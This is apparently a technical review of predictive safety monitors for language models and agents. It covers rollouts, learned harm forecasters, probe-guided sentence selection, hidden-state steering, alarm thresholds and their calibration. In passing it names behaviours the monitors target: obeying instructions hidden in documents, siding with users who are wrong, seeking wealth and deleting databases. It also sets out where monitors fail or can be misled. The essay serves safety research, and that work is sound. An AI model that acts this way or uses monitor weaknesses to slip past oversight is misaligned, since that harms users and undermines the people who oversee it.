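A language model can simulate its own future with rollouts, the sampled continuations that Kortukov and colleagues used to label their training data. With the same sampling settings, rollouts follow exactly the same probabilities as the real continuation. Engineers rarely have such a good model of their process. But rollouts can't show what the user will write next or what a tool will return.

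The drawback is the number of extra tokens. If the system runs ten rollouts of 200 tokens after every 20-token sentence, it generates 2,000 extra tokens for every 20 it keeps, or 100 times the original generation. Comparing several options multiplies the number of extra tokens again.

| Method | Tokens generated per 20-token sentence | Multiple of ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 20 | 1 |
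| Five candidate sentences, scored by a probe | 100 | 5 |
| One sentence, ten rollouts | 2,020 | 101 |
| Five candidate sentences, ten rollouts each | 10,100 | 505 |

Running the rollouts in parallel saves time but not computation. Even in parallel, a 200-token rollout takes four seconds at 50 tokens per second, while generating the sentence itself takes 0.4 seconds.

Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate. All ten will be harmless 35% of the time if the true risk is 10%, and 90% of the time if it is 1%. Estimating a 10% risk with a typical error of three percentage points takes 100 rollouts. Sampling rollouts to look for rare faults therefore requires a great deal of computation.

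Robotics researchers reduce the computation by simulating only a few steps and adding a learned estimate of everything that comes later. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes the settings of one such controller, TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead and evaluates 512 sampled sequences in each of six rounds before it acts. A language model would have to generate about 9,000 tokens to do the same for each output token. The method is practical for TD-MPC2 because it simulates the future in a small learned model.

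### Learning the risk from rollouts

A monitor can avoid rollouts at run time if it learns beforehand what they would show. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use this approach in StreamGuard, which learns to estimate the expected harm of a partial reply:

V(x, y) = E[J(x, y + continuation)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply so far, and J is a judge's score for the finished reply, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). E is the average over likely continuations. Control theorists call V a value function.

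Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the training target is an estimate from M rollouts, known as a Monte Carlo estimate:

v = (1/M) · [J₁ + J₂ + … + J_M]

The main setup used 16 continuations (M = 16), four from each of four open models. If the judge scores four of the continuations 1 and the rest 0, the target is 0.25. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but they get a high target if most continuations go on to give instructions.

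StreamGuard needs the rollouts only for training. At run time, it gives its estimate directly. The guard models in the study took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is less than half the 20 milliseconds it takes to generate one token at 50 tokens per second.

StreamGuard is a separate language model that reads text instead of the monitored model's hidden states. It therefore also works with closed models, but it needs far more computation than a probe. Its forecasts are based on how the four models used in its training would continue a text, so they may overstate the risk for a more cautious model.

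Kavumba and colleagues tested its timing on 813 unsafe responses, comparing it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard trained to detect when text has already become unsafe. Both models had 8 billion parameters.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Alarm late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| No alarm | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on a separate set of harmless responses | 4.5% | 4.6% |

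"On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence. In 91% of the responses, that was the opening sentence, so the monitor had almost nothing to base a forecast on except the user's request.

StreamGuard's advantage comes from catching more unsafe responses. About 97% of its alarms were on time, compared with 98% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The test supports using rollouts to create training labels, but it doesn't show that forecasting produced earlier alarms.

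Using the score of the most harmful rollout instead of the average of all 16 scores raised the share of on-time alarms to 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. Using the score of the most harmless rollout lowered the two figures to 82.5% and 4.1%. With rollouts only from Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of the alarms were on time, compared with 93.8% with rollouts only from Llama-3-8B.

Labeling each partial reply with how that reply actually ended takes less compute. Each ending is one random draw from the possible continuations, so with enough data a monitor trained this way should learn nearly the same average. The labels are much noisier, though, because averaging 16 independent rollouts reduces a label's variance to a sixteenth of what a single ending gives.

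### Calculating the future exactly

For faults of form, such as invalid code, a system can calculate the future risk without rollouts. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. In this simpler model, they can calculate the exact probability that the finished text will follow a given grammar. They then adjust the language model's choice of each next token v:

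new p(v) ∝ p(v) × P(valid output after v)

Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. The finished output would be valid 10% of the time after the first token and 90% of the time after the second. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of leading to a valid output gives 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.42, gives adjusted probabilities of about 14% and 86%.

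Many existing systems only block tokens that would break the grammar. That also ensures valid output, but it can lead the model to a point where every valid continuation is poor. Looking ahead makes this less likely. The forecast is exact only for the simpler model, so its quality depends on how well that model imitates the real one. The method also needs a rule that a parser can check, and no such rule exists for harmful advice or false claims.

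### Choosing between candidate sentences

A probe can compare possible futures for behaviors that no grammar describes. Kortukov and colleagues, whose probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting which way a response would go, use them in a method called Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG):

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, all continuing the same text.
2. The system runs each candidate through the model and reads the hidden states.
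3. A probe estimates how likely the final answer is to show the behavior after each candidate.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate and discards the others. To encourage the behavior, it keeps the one with the highest.
5. It repeats the process until the response is complete.

The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which was slightly more accurate than a linear probe. The table shows how often the models produced three unwanted behaviors before and after FPCG, with 100 test prompts for each behavior.

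| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with questionable requests | 70% → 29% | 48% → 36% | 16% → 3% | 52% → 32% |
| Following instructions hidden in a document | 62% → 28% | 79% → 73% | 85% → 58% | 86% → 78% |
| Siding with a user who was in the wrong | 70% → 14% | 70% → 33% | 59% → 43% | 66% → 40% |

FPCG reduced every behavior, but by very different amounts. It can only choose among sentences the model writes, so it has little effect if all ten lead to the same answer. This may explain why it worked best on the DeepSeek model, whose answer was unsettled on most prompts in every test.

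Kortukov and colleagues compared FPCG with a common form of activation steering. They took the average hidden state of answers with the behavior, subtracted the average for answers without it, and added a multiple of the difference at every token. They considered only steering strengths that made less than an additional 10% of responses unusable by breaking the required format.

On the DeepSeek model, FPCG had a stronger effect than activation steering on three of the six behaviors, a similar effect on one and a slightly weaker effect on two. It also preserved quality better, raising perplexity in one of 12 tests (six behaviors, each encouraged and discouraged), while activation steering raised it in nine.

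Results on the other models were mixed. On Qwen3-14B, FPCG did better than activation steering on all behaviors but one. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger on three behaviors, but it ruined almost every response on the other three. On QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger, but it failed to change one behavior that FPCG could.

At most 3% of FPCG's responses were unusable in 45 of 48 tests across the four models. The share reached 15% when FPCG encouraged the DeepSeek model to side with users, and 18% when it encouraged gpt-oss-20b to seek wealth.

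The comparison doesn't show how much of FPCG's success comes from forecasting. Choosing among complete sentences would probably preserve quality under any selection rule, because the model wrote each sentence without interference. The experiments don't include a version of FPCG that chooses sentences with a detection probe, which would help to separate the two effects.

FPCG also generates about ten times as many tokens, while activation steering adds almost none. Choosing between two candidates takes less computation and still improved the results significantly. The model could also save computation by writing alternatives only when the first candidate for a sentence looks risky. If 10% of sentences trigger four extra candidates each, the model generates 1.4 times as many tokens, compared with five times if every sentence gets four extra candidates. Kortukov and colleagues suggest varying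 the number of candidates but haven't tested it.

One can read FPCG as predictive control with a horizon of one sentence, although Kortukov and colleagues don't describe it that way. The candidate sentences are the possible actions, and the probe estimates how everything after the next sentence will score on the control objective. The system plans again after each choice.

FPCG also holds back output, since the system can't release a sentence before comparing it with the others. At 50 tokens per second, this delays a 20-token sentence by at least 0.4 seconds, but the rejected sentences never reach the user.

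### How many candidates are enough?

In *LLMPC*, Maher (2025) measured how the number of candidate plans affects the quality of the chosen plan. The language model GPT-4o-mini proposed plans for moving a weight on a spring to a target position by applying forces. A program simulated each plan and picked the one that scored best. The best possible plan was known, so Maher could calculate how much worse the chosen plan was.

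| Plans proposed | Average cost, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten plans. The program scored every plan correctly, so an extra plan could never make the choice worse.

Choosing the candidate sentence with the lowest score favors sentences whose risk the probe underestimates. If ten candidates are equally risky and the probe's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen sentence will look about 0.15 safer than it is, on average. The effect may be smaller in practice, because all the candidates follow the same text and the probe may misjudge them in similar ways. An operator should still measure the behavior of the finished responses, as Kortukov and colleagues did, rather than rely on the probe's scores for the chosen sentences.

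### Forecasting an agent's next steps

For an agent, the natural unit of planning is an action, and some violations depend on the order of several actions. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." The paper's monitor represents such rules in a formal logic. A language model labels what happens at each step, and a program checks whether the agent has broken a rule.

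They define a predictive monitor over k steps as a program that computes

F(h) = Pr[(f₀, f₁, …, f_k) ∈ π | h]

Here h is the history of inputs and outputs, f₀ is the verdict on the history so far, and f₁ to f_k are the verdicts after each of the next k steps. The set π contains the verdict sequences that the operator wants to predict, such as all sequences with at least one violation. To estimate F, the monitor samples several futures and counts how many have verdict sequences in π.

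The definition includes the current verdict, so a monitor can score well by recognizing violations that have already happened. An operator who wants early warning should restrict π to sequences that start without a violation. With this restriction, and with each token counted as one step, the early-warning test of De Negri and colleagues corresponds to k = 256.

Alamdari and colleagues also define an intervening monitor, which changes the agent's input or output so that the forecast gets no worse. They tested it with k = 3 on agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked a meal in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. When the forecast risk passed a threshold, the monitor used one of three responses:

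- It sampled five actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added a reminder of the rule that the agent was about to break.
- It replaced the action with one from a copy of the model that had instructions only to follow the rules.

In every combination of model and task, at least one of the three responses reduced violations, and task performance did not fall significantly. Trying three responses makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance, so an operator should choose the response on one set of tasks and measure its benefit on another.

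The sampling formula also leaves the later inputs empty when it simulates several of the agent's outputs in a row, so the simulated agent never sees the results of its new actions. A real agent might find a file missing or a payment rejected and change its plan. The omission probably matters little over three steps, but more over a longer horizon.

### When the response is slower than the forecast

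A forecast is useful only if the response can take effect before the end of the horizon, H steps ahead. Tessa and colleagues make this point about moderators who need time to review a post or enforce a decision. If an action takes d steps to work, it can affect only about the last H − d steps of the forecast. When d is greater than H, the action cannot change anything the controller predicts. Tessa and colleagues describe this extension to delayed actions mathematically but have not tested it.

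The table applies the rule to two monitors from the previous section. AERIC learns to recognize the 16 tokens before a harmful one, and De Negri and colleagues' probes make predictions 256 tokens ahead.

| Time until the response takes effect | Tokens left with a horizon of 16 | Tokens left with a horizon of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens (a fast halt) | 14 | 254 |
| 10 tokens | 6 | 246 |
| 72 tokens (waiting for the slowest guard model) | None | 184 |

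A predictive controller with too short a horizon will never intervene. In the earlier example, steering added a penalty of 5 points and reduced the expected harm by 20. If that reduction came only after the horizon, the simulation would count the penalty but not the reduction, so the controller would always choose to continue without steering.

With a longer horizon, rollouts take more compute, and the forecast is less certain because it depends on more tokens the model hasn't generated yet. A value function that covers the whole reply, like StreamGuard's, avoids a fixed cutoff, but to compare actions, it would still have to account for when each one takes effect.

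Planning ahead does not always work better than simpler feedback. In Tessa and colleagues' simulations, a moderator based on a PID controller had a lower total cost than one based on predictive control, both under stable conditions (0.061 versus 0.080) and during a surge of harmful posts (0.649 versus 0.908). However, both moderators estimated the effects of their actions over the next 50 steps, so the simulations did not test acting without a forecast. The predictive moderator also used a shortcut instead of simulating each full plan. Actions took effect immediately, so the simulations did not include the delays that predictive control is best suited to handle.

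### How close are existing systems to full predictive control?

No published monitor appears to run full predictive control over a language model's hidden states across tokens, though several systems do part of it. Such a monitor would simulate several tokens ahead under different sequences of steering, apply the first correction from the chosen sequence, and plan again at the next token.

The closest monitor is BRT-Align, which Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, tested on five open models. A small network reads the hidden state at each token and predicts the worst moment in the rest of the reply:

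V(t) = the lowest value of m(s) for any token s from t to the end

The safety margin m(s) is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text up to token s is offensive. If V(t) is zero or less, the monitor predicts that the reply will become offensive. When V(t) falls to a chosen threshold, the system tries small random changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

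Karnik and Bansal report that BRT-Align detected unsafe replies earlier and more accurately than two rival methods, and that steering made such replies substantially less frequent. But they evaluated the results with the same classifier that supplied the training targets. The tests therefore show that BRT-Align performs well when measured by this classifier, but they are weaker evidence that readers would find the replies less offensive.

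BRT-Align forecasts to the end of the reply and replans at each token, but it chooses only one correction at a time. Its network was also trained on unsteered replies, so it may incorrectly score an altered hidden state unlike any in its training data, and the search for the highest score could favor such errors.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) also treats generation as a path through hidden states. It uses safety classifiers to define a safe region and makes local corrections that steer the path away from unsafe regions, without planning the next several tokens.

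*Beyond Test-Time Memory* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the planning part. It adds a layer to the language model that simulates several future steps, finds the best sequence of actions and turns the first action into the representation of the next token. The layer uses the same kind of controller as Activation-LQR, though Activation-LQR plans over the model's layers for a single token. The new layer is meant to improve reasoning, and it raised scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 by up to 27.8%. Its cost function is learned along with the rest of the layer, so it doesn't represent a fault that an operator wants to prevent.

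| System | How far it looks ahead | What it chooses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPCG (Kortukov and colleagues) | To the final answer | One of ten sentences | A plan of several steps, and control of hidden states |
| BRT-Align (Karnik and Bansal) | To the end of the reply | One change to the hidden state | A plan of several corrections |
| *BarrierSteer* | No forecast over several tokens | A local correction to the hidden state | A plan of several corrections |
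| Activation-LQR (Skifstad and colleagues) | To the last layer of the current token | Corrections at each layer | Planning across tokens |
| CLABS (Eshraghi and colleagues) | No forecast | Whether to steer the token | A forecast |
| Planning layer (Wang and colleagues) | Several simulated steps | The representation of the next token | A cost for faults |

The main obstacle to a full version is predicting how steering affects later tokens without too much computation. Rollouts of the steered language model would be accurate, but the system would need a separate set for every steering plan. A small learned model would be faster, but it would have to compress a great deal of information, because the next token depends on stored vectors from every layer for every earlier token, and their number grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal replace these vectors with a single vector from one layer and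 assume that the language model always picks the most probable token. A controller for ordinary chat would also have to plan for the randomness in the language model's choices.

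## When is a forecast worth its false alarms?

A monitor that forecasts faults can prevent them, but it also interrupts responses that would have turned out fine. Operators can instead reduce users' exposure to faults by using a faster detector, or by holding back output and deleting the faulty part before users see it. The best option depends on how often responses fail, how much harm each faulty token and each interruption does, and how long users will wait.

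### What each remedy costs

Suppose a share q of responses fail, and a late alarm exposes E faulty tokens that each do harm h. The monitor interrupts a share *a* of healthy responses at a cost of c each. If every failure triggers an alarm sooner or later, the expected cost per response is

faster detector: q · h · E + (1 − q) · a · c

held-back output: q · h · max(0, E − B) + (1 − q) · a · c + w · B

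forecast: q · h · (1 − e) · E + (1 − q) · a · c

Here B is the number of tokens held back, w is the penalty for delaying a response by one token, and e is the share of failures that a warning prevents. A faster detector reduces E. A buffer removes up to B tokens of exposure but delays every response. A forecast removes all the exposure for some failures, usually with a higher *a*.

### A thousand responses from Apertus

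The loop study by De Negri and colleagues has enough detail to fill in these formulas. About 32 of every 1,000 Apertus responses fell into a loop. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the probe warned of about 21 loops before they began, caught the other 11 after onset, and raised false alarms on about 54 healthy responses. A few of those 54 may have been real faults, because the study counts a response as healthy if it loops for a while and then ends by itself.

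One of the study's text rules, which counts how often the latest phrase has already occurred, can serve as the ordinary detector. It caught 99% of the loops, with a median delay of 187 tokens after onset, and raised false alarms on 31 healthy responses (3.2%). In the table, every late alarm, including the probe's, is counted as 187 tokens late, and every intervention after an alarm is assumed to work. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested any intervention based on their warnings.

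| Remedy, per 1,000 responses | Faulty tokens exposed | Healthy responses interrupted | Added wait per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule | 6,000 | 31 | None |
| Text rule, if it were twice as fast | 3,000 | 31 | None |
| Text rule with 187 tokens held back | 0 | 31 | 3.7 seconds |
| Forecasting probe | 2,100 | 54 | None |

Compared with the text rule, the probe avoids about 3,900 faulty tokens but interrupts 23 more healthy responses. It is the better choice if one interruption does less harm than about 170 tokens of looping text. Against a detector twice as fast as the text rule, that threshold drops to about 40 tokens. A detector with a delay below 64 tokens would avoid more faulty tokens than the probe and interrupt fewer healthy responses.

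Holding back output isn't worth the delay here. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait a total of 62 minutes to avoid two minutes of looping text. Since delays vary, a real buffer would also have to be longer than the median delay. Holding back output is much more worthwhile when a monitor recognizes the fault within 12 tokens, a wait of about a quarter of a second, or when nobody is watching the job.

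Loops also start late, so a chat service that slows its display, as described earlier, would need to slow it only a little. If it displayed 38 tokens per second while the model generated 50, it would be holding back almost 200 tokens when the model reached token 820, near the median loop onset on Apertus.

### Mild and severe responses

How disruptive an interruption is depends mostly on what the system does after the alarm. If it resamples one 20-token sentence, the 23 extra interruptions mean regenerating 460 tokens, while the forecast could avoid about 3,900 faulty ones. If regenerating a token is as bad as producing a faulty one, the forecast is worthwhile even if resampling prevents only one loop in eight.

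Now suppose the system ends the conversation, and that this is as bad for the user as 1,000 tokens of looping text. The extra interruptions then do as much harm as 23,000 tokens of looping text, about six times as much as the forecast prevents. Of the 75 alarms that come while the text is still healthy, 54 would end a conversation that had nothing wrong with it.

The threshold should also depend on what the monitor does after an alarm. The probe warned before 43% of loops with a false-alarm budget of 1%, 66% with 5% and 75% with 10%. Going from 1% to 5% interrupts about six more responses for each additional warning, and going from 5% to 10% interrupts about 14. That may be acceptable if the monitor resamples the response, but almost certainly isn't if it ends the conversation.

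A response to an alarm that looks mild can still do a lot of damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%.

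An agent based on Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly without intervention. In one comparison, it answered 51% correctly when the critic intervened and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random. Better predictions would not have helped much, since even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success to 64.7%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, often when it already had the right answer.

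Vasudev and colleagues express the tradeoff in a formula:

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervention pays only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time. In the full test, adding warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

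The same reasoning applies to a single alarm. On Apertus, 21 of the 75 early alarms, or 28%, come before a loop. To do more good than harm, the response to an alarm must therefore be over about 2.6 times as likely to rescue a failing answer as to spoil a healthy one. Resampling a sentence could plausibly achieve that. On ALFWorld, undoing an agent's actions was more likely to spoil a healthy run than to rescue a failing one, and it helped overall only because almost every run was failing anyway.

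### When a single tool call does the harm

If harm adds up token by token, a late alarm still prevents most of it. A loop on Apertus typically runs for almost 3,300 tokens, so an alarm after 187 tokens avoids 94% of them. A forecast could prevent at most the remaining 6%.

A tool call that deletes a database does all its harm at once, so an alarm even one token after the call runs is too late to prevent any of it. Suppose 32 of 1,000 agent tasks contain such a call, each call does as much harm as 100 interruptions, and monitors have the same error rates as on Apertus. These rates are only illustrative, since a harmful call may be much harder to predict than a loop.

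| Remedy | Harmful calls that run | Healthy tasks interrupted | Total cost, in interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after the call | 32 | 31 | 3,231 |
| Forecast | 11 | 54 | 1,154 |
| Hold each call for a check that catches 90% | 3.2 | 31 | 351, plus the wait |

The forecast now easily beats the late detector, and even a severe response is worthwhile if a harmful call is more than 2.6 times as bad as an interruption. Holding the call is better still, because it delays only the calls and the checker can read the whole command. A forecast is most useful where that check fails, for example when a command looks harmless and only the agent's earlier steps reveal its purpose. It can also start a slow review early, so the verdict is ready when the agent writes the call.

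Holding a particular call also avoids stopping an agent that may never make that call. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car at an intersection that can safely turn left or right but would break a rule by going straight. A single forecast for all three paths covers too wide a range of outcomes to be informative, so they forecast each path separately. Likewise, an agent that may read or delete a file is dangerous only if it deletes the file.

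### From scores to alarm policies

These comparisons assume that the operator knows the monitor's real error rates. AUROC doesn't supply them, because an alarm policy also needs a threshold, a rule for combining scores and a unit for counting false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes fixing eight things before a test:

- what the monitor predicts
- what other information is available at that moment
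- which cases count as the same task
- when the monitor reads the score
- the unit for counting alarms
- the simpler monitor it has to beat
- the data for setting the threshold
- the costs

Gao then tested probes on four tasks. The table shows three of them, with thresholds set on separate data.

| Task | AUROC | Detected at a 5% budget | Detected at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
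| Predicting that a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

The monitors in the first two rows combine hidden states with features of the text, and improved on the text features alone. The third, a probe on the average hidden state over the agent's input, caught none of 38 cases at the 5% budget. That test is small, and it fell two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

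The agent test also shows that a false-alarm budget can fail to carry over to new tasks. Gao's main probe used a threshold meant to give false alarms on 10% of cases, but it gave them on 18.7% (14 of 75). If the calibration and test cases had been alike, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. An operator who relied on the 10% budget would have interrupted nearly twice as many healthy tasks as planned.

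A strict false-alarm budget also requires a minimum number of healthy cases. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m healthy cases. If 5% of all healthy cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did would be 0.95 to the power of m. This first drops below 5% at m = 59, so establishing a 5% budget with 95% confidence takes at least 59 healthy cases. A 10% budget takes 29. Gao's fourth task had only 23, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and its false-alarm rate of zero was meaningless.

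The cases must also be independent of each other. In Gao's agent test, one case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. False alarms add up over attempts as they do over tokens, so a 5% false alarm rate per attempt can mean a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per task.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simple method called risk control to set the threshold. If k of n healthy calibration responses would trigger an alarm, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

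(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 100 healthy calibration responses and a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor can raise an alarm on at most 4 of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average, but an unlucky calibration set can still lead to too many alarms. Gao's stricter rule limits that risk. To keep the rate within the budget with 95% confidence, it allows only one alarm among the same 100 responses. Neither guarantee holds if live traffic differs from the calibration data, as it did in Gao's agent test.

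Schirmer and colleagues tested the single threshold on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations. They compared it with e-valuators, which train a separate model for each step and accumulate evidence in a statistical test. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions in some settings, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution (measured from its start, not from the first wrong step).

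The choice of signal mattered more than the statistics applied to it. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while monitoring the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half.

Risk control can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. This suits an irreversible tool call, where a miss does far more harm than an interruption. The operator must then accept the resulting false-alarm rate, which was high in the mathematics tests when the limit on misses was strict.

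### Apparent foresight in a hospital model

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
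|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct was about the same as the share of patients who had sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

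Part of the drop occurs simply because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell by more, 0.15, between the same two cutoffs.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which trains on each hospital's own data. Its inputs still include medication, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In a test on 227,091 hospital stays, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but staff received a great many alerts, few of them correct. A high AUROC alone can't show that the alerts come before doctors suspect sepsis.

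The same leak can occur in a language model. If the training responses come from a service with a safety filter, a probe may learn to recognize the filter's warning message or the model's apology. Developers can check for this by discarding all scores after the first sign that a person or system has detected the problem, as Kamran and colleagues did.

### Checking a forecast after acting on it

When an operator prevents a predicted failure, the log has no record that the forecast was right. Suppose resampling prevents 80% of the loops that the Apertus probe warns about. The operator's log would then contain 75 early alarms, with loops following only about four of them. The probe's warnings were right 28% of the time, but an operator calculating that rate from the log would get about 5%.

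The remedy is to take no action on a random share of alarms. If the system ignores one early alarm in ten, it leaves seven or eight cases untouched per 1,000 responses. Estimating the 28% with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 80 such cases, or nearly 11,000 responses. In about 22 of these cases, a loop would start that the system could have prevented, though the ordinary text rule could still stop it.

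A language model server can often check whether an alarm was false without exposing anyone to the original answer. It can save the model's state at the alarm, send the user a resampled answer, and finish the original in the background. This stops working once the original needs a user's reply or a real tool's result to continue, because the continuation no longer depends only on the model.

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic, which also shows what would have happened without intervention. But these pairs can mislead if the two runs sample different tokens. If an agent succeeds half of the time, an intervention that does nothing will still seem to rescue some runs and spoil others. Running the baseline twice shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Small pilots also give imprecise estimates of how often intervention spoils a run that would have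 succeeded, since at a success rate of 10.7%, 50 tasks yield only about five successes.

Interventions also change the text that the probe monitors. In the example above, about 15 loops remain after resampling, and the probe gave no warning for 11 of them. Its early-warning rate in the log drops from 66% to about 28%, although the probe hasn't changed. Retraining on that log would make the probe worse, because the hidden states before each prevented loop are labeled healthy. With steering, the monitor may also misjudge the altered hidden states, as noted earlier for BRT-Align.

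The random untouched cases also help with retraining. If the system ignores one early alarm in ten, the operator can count each ignored case ten times in the retraining data, in place of the cases the system altered. The threshold has to suit the policy that will run. Gao notes that a system that stops an agent at the first alarm needs its own calibration and test, since it never reaches the later attempts. When Gao counted only one attempt per task, a monitor that combined hidden states and text detected from 0% to 96% of the failures at a 10% budget, depending on which attempt was counted. An operator should therefore recalibrate with the response switched on, and again whenever the model or the response changes.

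Ignoring alarms at random isn't acceptable when ignoring a single one could let the agent delete a database. The operator can instead let the agent continue in a copy of the system with simulated tools, or have a person review each held call and record whether it was harmful. Both methods are weaker than ignoring alarms at random, because an agent may behave differently with simulated tools, and a reviewer who knows that the monitor raised an alarm may tend to agree with it. Mixing in some calls that raised no alarm, without telling the reviewer which is which, reduces that bias and reveals some of the harmful calls that the monitor missed.
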